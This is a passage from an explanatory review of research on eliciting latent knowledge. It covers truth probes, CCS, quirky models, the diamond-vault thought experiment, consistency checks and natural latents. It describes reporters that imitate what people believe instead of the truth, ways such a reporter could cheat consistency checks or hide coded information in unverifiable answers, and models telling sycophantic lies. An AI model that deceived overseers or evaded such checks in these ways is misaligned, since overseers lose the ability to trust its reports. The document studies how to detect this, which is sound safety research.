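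A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Both fit the labels, but they differ on Bob's questions. In the most demanding test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions had to identify the correct answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on hard questions, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap:

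| Method | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 75% |
| Difference between average activations | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones, unlabelled | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, unlabelled | 15% |

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%. So the labels usually led to the correct answer, even though they fitted the model's output just as well as they fitted the correct answer.

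On harder questions, probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model would say. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on the training distribution as the probe on the best layer. This rule needs no labels for hard questions, but they adopted it after seeing that middle layers generalised better.

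A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap, so the remaining errors don't mean that the answers were missing from the models there. Most of those errors came from using easy labels in one context to find a direction that would also work in the other.

Using the hard questions without labels made CCS worse. Mallen and colleagues don't establish why, but mixing the two contexts may have made some other feature more prominent. Prompt wording mattered too. With one model, mixing ten or more prompt formats lowered CCS from 67% of the gap to slightly below zero, while logistic regression on pairs of answers fell only from 87% to 83%.

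*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the test on recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again scored above 0.70 AUROC on Bob's hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to flag activations unlike those for Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of about 0.94. Such a detector can warn that a model may not be answering truthfully, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

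Some of the deliberate errors were hard to teach to a probe. For example, Bob labels a city a regional capital if it is the region's largest city. A probe trained on those labels still scored 0.89 against the truth, compared with a ceiling of 0.93, perhaps partly because the largest city often is the capital. This resembles weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's mistaken labels and may become more accurate than the supervisor. However, weak labels don't reliably produce a stronger concept, since the mistaken answers about hemispheres were much easier to learn and a probe trained on them scored 0.53 against the truth.

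The quirky models' fine-tuning rewarded correct answers in Alice's contexts, apparently including answers to hard questions. This may have made the correct answers easier to find in the activations. A model working beyond human knowledge would lack this advantage.

### Tests with more prominent rivals

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether such methods still work when the data contain a feature more prominent than truth. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Each method could use unlabelled hard examples, labelled easy examples, or both.

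The easy set consisted of number comparisons of the form "X is larger than Y". One method trained a linear probe on the labels for these comparisons and applied it directly to the hard task. The unsupervised probes used either CCS or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations for the two answers differ most. A prompting method labelled examples with the model's own answers, put those labels into the next prompt, and repeated the process. Random probes served as a baseline, and methods with access to the correct labels showed what was achievable.

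The first hard task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. In one version, the researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and added to the prompt that a professor had given its answer. In other versions, they changed the punctuation or tense of one solution. None of these cues carried any information about which solution was correct.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or tense. They didn't measure prominence separately, so this is still a hypothesis.

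Two further tasks used features that already occur in real text. One collection contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method followed the leaning labels when the prompt asked about leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the labels for leaning than with those for accuracy.

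The other collection contains online comments, some toxic and some sexually explicit. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except repeated prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Stating the intended concept in the prompt usually didn't determine which concept the probe found.

Unequal numbers of true and false examples caused a different problem. CCS removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" activations. If every training claim is correct, "Yes" is always the true answer, so this step should also remove information about truth. As expected, CCS and PCA did worse on maths when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both did about as well as with balanced data, or better, which the same reasoning doesn't explain.

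In a more realistic task, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The probe trained only on number comparisons did best, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model. No other method exceeded 0.75. The probe transferred well even though its labels had nothing to do with computer security, but the same kind of probe scored only 0.67 on the smaller model.

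In the last test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should give the opinions middling scores and the maths solutions high or low ones. To measure this, they divided half the variance of the maths scores by the variance of an equal mixture of maths and opinion scores. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60% on this measure.

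In a summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues give two reasons. Some unsupervised probes learned to separate maths from politics. Other methods treated opinions as facts, and the repeated prompting classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

### Adding easy labels to an unsupervised search

The study also tested the idea that a few labels could select among concepts found without them. One version trains a single probe on a weighted sum of two losses:

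total loss = CCS loss on the hard examples + λ × labelled loss on the easy examples

where λ is the weight given to the labels. The hope is that the first term limits the probe to features that are prominent in the hard examples and the second rules out those unrelated to truth.

For example, suppose the activations represent truth as 1 or −1 and agreement with the professor as 3 or −3. Agreement is always zero on the easy number comparisons, because they don't mention the professor. Suppose also that one probe reads only truth and another reads only agreement, both with weights of length 1. On the maths problems, the truth probe has a CCS loss of 0.072 and the agreement probe has a loss of 0.002, so the agreement probe would be chosen on CCS alone. On the number comparisons, the truth probe has a labelled loss of 0.313, while the agreement probe gives every answer a probability of 0.5 and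 has a loss of 0.693. The truth probe has the lower total loss whenever λ is above about 0.18.

But a third probe can have a low loss on both terms without using truth. Suppose the model also represents whether the first number in a comparison is larger, with values of 2 and −2. This feature fits all the easy labels and is zero on the maths problems. A probe that divides its weight equally between this feature and agreement has a total loss of 0.23 at λ = 1, compared with 0.39 for the truth probe, because it can fit the easy labels with one feature and follow the professor with the other. Adding the losses doesn't require the same concept to explain both sets of examples.

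In the experiments, the combined loss sometimes did better than other methods but didn't reliably solve any of the three problems. It was among the methods that followed political leaning rather than accuracy, and toxicity rather than sexual explicitness. It was also overconfident about political opinions. On the malicious commands with the larger model, adding the unsupervised loss gave worse results than using the easy labels alone.

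Canavan and colleagues also used the easy labels to choose among ready-made candidates. They took 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, measured each one's AUROC on the number comparisons, and gave those with higher AUROCs exponentially more weight. A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 gets 20 times as much weight as one with 0.6. This is a soft form of selection, since if one of 128 candidates scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the good one gets only 30% of the total weight.

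Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that did not follow political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy. But this isn't clear evidence that the easy labels helped, because one of the ensembles used no labels and weighted its components by majority agreement. In the comments task, the ensembles also followed the more prominent feature.

### How truth probes transfer between kinds of statement

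The choice of easy examples may explain some of these failures. A probe trained only on statements of the form "X is larger than Y" could learn whether the first number is larger instead of whether the statement is true, and it would then be wrong on "X is smaller than Y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes that were trained on the first form and tested on the second. They were right 7% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B. A classifier that saw only the wording was right 0% of the time, so the smaller model's probe behaved much like one that ignored the word "smaller". These were older models and a different kind of probe, so the results don't show what the 2026 probes had learned. Canavan and colleagues tried adding other easy sets in preliminary tests on maths, but this had little effect.

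Negation can cause the same reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar facts from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those facts, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same facts also worked on negated ones. Accuracy on the simple facts therefore did not predict which layers would fail on the negated ones.

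Several studies report much better transfer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), probes generalised well across logical transformations and from simple statements to question answering, and more capable models represented truth more consistently under negation. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector on Qwen2.5-1.5B using answers about one subject (geography, science or history), and every reported test on a different subject gave a perfect AUROC of 1. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the study didn't test the detector on lies in a different format.

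*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found the opposite in three other language models. Probes trained on one task often failed on others, and most pairs of probes pointed in clearly different directions.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that models contain some directions that track truth in many domains and others that track it in only one. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of both.

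The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

The probes scored about the same when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, a true statement counts as the lie because it violates what the user expects. A perfect probe for literal truth would therefore score 0, and a perfect probe for meeting expectations would score 1, but the actual probes scored neither 0 nor 1. A probe trained on this test scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement.

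Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well in each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. The activations therefore contained a direction that worked in all the domains, but labels from a single domain had not identified it. This is the labelled-support problem in a real network. Finding that direction required labels from the domains where transfer had failed.

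In one study, the similarity between a probe's direction and that of a probe trained on the target domain explained 98% of the variation in how well the first probe transferred, measured by AUROC. This similarity measure gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. The ordinary angle between the probes explained only 56%, so it may exaggerate how separate the "geometries of truth" are. But the weighted measure still needs labels from the target domain, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on cases that nobody can label.

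Transfer also depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. On sycophantic lies, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.62 in its chat version. So a probe that works on one version of a model may not work on the next.

### Hard questions with known answers

All these experiments use an answer key written by people who know the answers to the hard questions, so a human simulator that imitates an expert would also get a perfect score. Burns suspects that current language models may represent something like what a person would call true, and no separate notion of truth. The tests can show that a probe generalizes from easy questions to harder ones, or that it ignores a particular false cue, but they can't show whether it tracks truth or the best human opinion.

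Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a probe follows a professor's opinion on maths problems with known solutions, we have little reason to trust it on problems nobody can solve that contain a similar cue. The quirky models are useful here because their designers chose the rival concept and knew exactly where it differed from the truth, so they could see which of the two a probe had followed.

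Canavan and colleagues also used the correct answers to set up the unsupervised methods. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on the original maths problems, and they decided which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". The second choice supplies only one bit, but someone without an answer key would need another way to get it. Both choices make the unsupervised methods look somewhat better than they would be in practice, so a test biased against these methods is unlikely to explain the drops in accuracy.

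In these tests too, problems count as hard only relative to others in the same set. The hardest quarter of a set of addition problems may resemble the easiest quarter far more than a new scientific claim resembles a comparison between two numbers. High transfer within such a range gives some reason to expect transfer to cases slightly beyond what people can check, but Hase and colleagues' results suggest that it may weaken as the gap in difficulty grows. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also don't cover an AI system that deliberately interferes with attempts to read its activations.

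They are most concerned about failures that nobody notices. On the maths problems, people can use the answer key to see that a probe has started to follow the professor. If people used the same probe to look for AI lawbreaking that no human could recognise, its scores might look just as confident, but there would be no correct labels to check them against.

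## What can settle the concept where human labels run out?

People can label more cases when they have more information. In the diamond example, someone who watches only the camera footage can't recognise a perfect fake, but the person who planted the fake knows it is there. Labels from better-informed people can therefore exclude some of the rival concepts.

### Labels from people who know more

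Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. If the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of and the operator exploits one, an observer who checks three at random will miss it 97% of the time. A reporter that imitates this observer gets most of the operator's labels wrong, so training excludes it.

Training doesn't exclude a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws, because this reporter matches every label the operator can give. It fails only when a trick relies on something no person knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a computer's memory. A very capable AI might find such tricks.

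Later events can also provide labels. If the fake picture tears after a week, people can go back and label the earlier footage correctly. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a human simulator can also use the predictor's forecast of the later footage, and answer as a person would after seeing all of it. It would then differ from a truthful reporter only on fakes that people never discover.

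Other entrants proposed hiding random parts of the input, so that a human simulator would have to guess which clues the labeler had seen. But a modified simulator could still give the best answer under that uncertainty, and it might be simpler than a direct translator. If the labels instead come from realistic simulations, where the truth is known, a reporter might translate directly in the simulations but imitate people in the real world.

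A more ambitious idea is to have AI assistants teach people whatever the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but point out that a network that predicts how proteins fold may cost much less to train than one that can explain the folding to people. People with assistants might therefore always learn less than a predictor trained for the same money. People could instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but that model may have no variable for "diamond". They would then face the original problem of working out which of its variables together represent a diamond.

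### Preferring simple or fast reporters

Training can also favour some reporters for reasons unrelated to their answers. A preference for simplicity can favour either the direct translator or the human simulator, depending on how much the network's concepts differ from people's. A limit on computing time is more promising, because a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed.

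In a large enough predictor, however, looking things up is slow too. If the answer depends on many of its trillions of variables, imitating a person may take less time. The time limit would still favour the direct translator if the training cases required human reasoning that was slow to imitate and the direct translator got them right. An encrypted message wouldn't help, for example, because neither reporter can read it. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a suitable set of training cases exists, but they consider this objection less damaging than the earlier ones.

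Another proposal is to penalise reporters that depend on results the predictor computes late. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft takes place. But suppose a thief first disables the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the predictor has worked out the first step, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as the diamond is certain either to be safe or to look safe will therefore answer sooner than the direct translator.

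Several contest entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two scenes have identical footage but the diamond is missing from only one, a direct translator's answers differ and a human simulator's don't. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then picks one at random, using the predictor's state as the seed that determines the choice.

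Suppose 100 scenes have the same footage, a thief has taken the diamond in five of them, and a person would put the chance of theft at 5%. The random reporter also announces about five thefts, so its answers vary as much as the direct translator's. But it mostly announces them in the wrong scenes. In 400 such scenes with 20 thefts, it would correctly report about one.

Other entrants tried to exclude this reporter by requiring its answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little with that. However, a reporter could encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Requiring answers to be consistent makes such codes harder to construct, but the Alignment Research Center expects that some details will always be unconstrained, especially when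 tampering is possible.

Another proposal penalises abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the thief did almost the same thing as on the ninth. But an honest reporter's answers can also jump. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning.

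### Checking answers against one another

Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers with one another instead of with labels. Suppose the footage shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the camera. If it shows one, the only inconsistent pair of answers to "Is the diamond there?" and "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" is "no" to both, which leaves three consistent pairs. A person fooled by a perfect fake would say that the diamond is there and nobody has tampered with the camera, which is wrong but consistent.

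Comparing answers across many situations is a stricter test. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a plan repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. People think this is harmless, but it corrupts the camera 49% of the time. The vault also has an independent 1% chance of stopping the thief. The footage therefore shows a diamond in about half of these cases. People think that tampering is as unlikely as stopping the thief, at 1% each, so when they see the diamond they consider the two explanations equally likely. The two reporters then give these answers across all the cases:

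| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | under 1% |

The human simulator almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. This pattern is typical of someone who infers causes from what the camera shows, and people could penalise it without understanding what the memory trick does.

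A reporter trained against this check could imitate a person and then adjust its answers until the suspicious pattern disappeared. To do so, it has to know where people's expectations are wrong. It might be able to find those errors without running the enormous predictor many times, by using a far smaller model that is only slightly better than people's. Christiano and colleagues suspect a reporter can always cheat in some way, because otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth without any other assumption. They call this argument far from watertight and think a better check might exist.

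### Keeping several probes

Another approach is to keep several rival concepts and look for the cases on which they differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output heads, each of which works as a separate classifier. Every head has to fit the labels, but the heads should also give unrelated answers on a second, unlabelled collection. Lee and colleagues measure how related two heads' answers are by their mutual information:

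I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b.

In their example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the unlabelled ones show all four combinations equally often. If one head classifies the animal and the other the background, each pair of answers has probability 0.25 and the mutual information between their answers is zero. It is 1 bit if both heads classify the animal, or if one always contradicts the other on these photographs, so the method doesn't reward heads for reversing each other's answers. Once the heads separate the two concepts, a label for one cow on sand is enough to choose between them.

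Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. On each method's hardest combination of bird and background, the selected head was right 82% of the time, and with four extra labels it beat two other methods that used 128. Accuracy was 36% when they applied the same selection step to two independently trained networks. The results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where accuracy on the hardest group was 55%. A rival method reached 81% with labels for the misleading feature and 41% without them.

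The method needs unlabelled cases where the rival concepts imply different labels, and someone who can label a few of them. Nobody can label a perfect fake. Lee and colleagues describe one way to choose a head without new labels. In a test where each input combined a digit with a photograph of a vehicle, they could see which half of the image each head relied on and pick the head that used the vehicle. This worked because the two concepts occupied different parts of the image, whereas the footage has no separate parts for the truth about the diamond and people's beliefs about it.

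If nobody can settle a disagreement between probes, people can still be cautious by approving a plan only when every probe classifies the diamond as safe. This works if at least one probe detects the theft. The Alignment Research Center thinks that getting even one direct translator into such a set would be most of the achievement. It also warns against selecting reporters whose answers match the rest of the set, because if training favours certain human simulators, theirs are the answers that will match.

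If any probe can veto a plan, adding probes means rejecting more safe plans. Ten probes that each independently reject 5% of safe plans will together reject about 40%. Forcing probes to differ can also make each of them worse. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles (2023)*, sets of image classifiers that disagreed more were less accurate on average, unless researchers added a further selection step. And if the set could include every concept that fits the labels, each plan outside the labelled cases would be rejected by at least one of them. The approach therefore needs a limit on which concepts count as serious rivals.

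### Training across levels of oversight

Human judgements vary in quality, and a model might learn from the variation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes adding a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the data. This is meant to exclude the concept "whatever these evaluators approve of", because a model that ignored the description would fit the training data less well.

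In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from two progressive and two conservative points of view, with a description of the point of view in each prompt. When asked for unbiased answers, the model treated opposing positions even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for models trained without descriptions or with shuffled ones. The original model scored 82.0% without fine-tuning, so it already had a usable concept of even-handedness, and the descriptions only reduced the damage from biased training. The AI judge also came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, so the comparison may favour that family's style.

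The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | s or 1, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage between 33% and 100%. At a suggestibility of 0%, which never occurred in training, the model averaged 73.8% accuracy, compared with 51.5% without descriptions and 48.4% with shuffled ones. The method failed in three of the nine runs, where the model stayed as sycophantic as the original. The researchers chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at s = 0.25, so they used feedback from a stricter level than any in the training data.

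The rewards make this a fairly mild test of extrapolation. Rejecting a wrong answer already earns more than agreeing with it whenever s is below 1, which covers half of the training range. Averaged over the range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1, the same as rejecting it, so a model without descriptions gains nothing by checking the sum. The descriptions let the model work out when the correct answer earns more. But a suggestibility of 0% only calls for answers that evaluators in the training data had already rewarded, whereas a question about a perfect fake would call for one they had not.

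The level of oversight resembles the auxiliary variable u from the second section because it is observed and takes several values. Unlike u, it changes the feedback while the hidden facts stay the same. The theorems about u also rely only on comparisons between values that occur in the data, so they guarantee nothing about a new value.

If the rule for how feedback improves with oversight is known, ratings from several levels of oversight could still determine the truth. Suppose a scene has a true value T and an apparent value B. A careless evaluator's rating is 0.6T + 0.4B, and a careful one's is 0.8T + 0.2B. Doubling the careful rating and subtracting the careless one gives exactly T. If a stolen diamond has T = 0 and B = 10, the ratings are 4 and 2, and the calculation gives 0. But if a perfect fake fools both evaluators, both ratings are 10 and so is the result, because comparing levels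 of oversight reveals only the errors that change from one level to the next.

The Alignment Research Center made a similar objection to contest entries that proposed training a model on labels from a series of increasingly careful judges, H(1) to H(N). The model might learn to imitate a later judge, H(M), who is better than all of them but still misses certain kinds of tampering. Stating each judge's level in the prompt makes it harder for a single H(M) to fit all the data. But the model may then learn how real judgements arise at each level, and give no sensible answer for a level that no real judge could reach.

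*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses this problem but does not solve it. It argues that a model will probably take the description of an ideal evaluator at least partly at face value, because the descriptions in its training data were informative. It also argues that people can describe how they give feedback more accurately than they can give the right feedback, so even imperfect descriptions may help.

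### Concepts that people and models might share

A few labels would do much more to identify a concept if people and models already shared most of their concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they do. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds and learning systems should converge on the same compact summaries of the world, because these contain the information that matters for prediction. *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of the research programme, distinguishes this claim from a mathematical one that describes such summaries as information the world contains redundantly.

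If the hypothesis is true, most rival concepts are unnatural, and labels only have to distinguish among the few that remain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the possible meanings before hearing it.

They also prove when a concept is certain to have a counterpart in another model. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

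- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions for two distant regions of the same container. We can measure the temperature from either region alone, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the other.

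If Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any latent variables Bob uses that also satisfy mediation, because X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ and Bob's variables must account for everything the two observations have in common. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₂ tells him nothing more about X₁ once he knows it. If Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variables whichever ones he uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

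The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two majorities nearly always agree. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

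For a natural latent, then, some direct translator must exist, but the theorem doesn't show which function of Bob's variables it is. Suppose the drawing program makes two pictures of the same figure, each with its own random background. Size and colour together meet both conditions, and so do the two blends from the first section, because either pair can be calculated from the other. We still need labels to determine which function of the shared information people call "size".

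The conditions also fail in some of the cases that matter most. If a theft leaves no trace in the footage, nobody can infer it from either half, so it isn't redundant between the two. People's belief that the diamond is safe might still meet the conditions, for example if it shows both in what they say and in what they do later. Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same two observations, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent.

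### Where could the missing information come from?

An argument about automated ontology identification gives a reason to doubt that a small, narrow set of labels could be enough. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or a model uses to describe the world. The argument is about an automatic method that uses a predictor and labels for easy cases to find a reporter. The method guarantees that the reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that it correctly outputs "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set.

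People could then add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor, and apply the method again. If the method succeeds in every round, the process can stop only when no cases are left. So a method guaranteed to generalise slightly also seems guaranteed to generalise without limit.

Some of the later cases would require people to revise their concepts. Suppose a plan turns everything in the vault into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The diamond is as good as before. But if a surgical robot did the same to a pet dog, the dog would look healthy and then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Whether this dog counts as "healthy" depends on what people care about, and a few labels for ordinary dogs contain very little information about that. Proponents of the argument conclude that no automatic method can have both guarantees, though they haven't proved it.

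One reply is that the process could continue forever without covering much. For example, an essay classifier might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text, so it would keep covering new cases without ever reaching a new topic. To reach every case, the method would have to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round, which is a much stronger guarantee than settling some new cases each time.

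Another reply is that repetition can't create information, so if the original labels and assumptions don't determine the answer to a hard case, no number of rounds will. Proponents agree, and see this as a reason to doubt that the guarantees are possible. But the labels and assumptions together might determine more than people expect, in which case the rounds would be steps in calculating the answer.

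Critics have also argued, more directly, that a safe reporter has to refuse to answer a hard question if two possible worlds have the same easy labels but different answers to it. But taken strictly, this argument would also rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, because some odd concept always fits the same labelled photographs. Learning works in practice because learners prefer some concepts to others.

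A reporter could also be allowed to answer "ambiguous". A planner could then avoid mirror-image dogs and choose plans for which the answer is clear. But the reporter must recognise which cases are ambiguous. Turning a dog around is harmless while mirroring it is fatal, and a reporter can't learn which changes matter from labelled examples that include neither.

Weakening the first guarantee doesn't help much. If each round has an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance that all the labels are right falls below half after 69 rounds. Comparing several predictors with different sensors could reveal errors, but only to the extent that the predictors make different mistakes.

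Besides the easy labels, the predictor has learned from a huge number of unlabelled observations. If it shares people's natural concepts, the labels only have to identify the right one. This is more plausible for the location of a diamond, which affects many things a predictor might observe, than for the health of a mirror-image dog, where people have not yet decided what "health" should mean.
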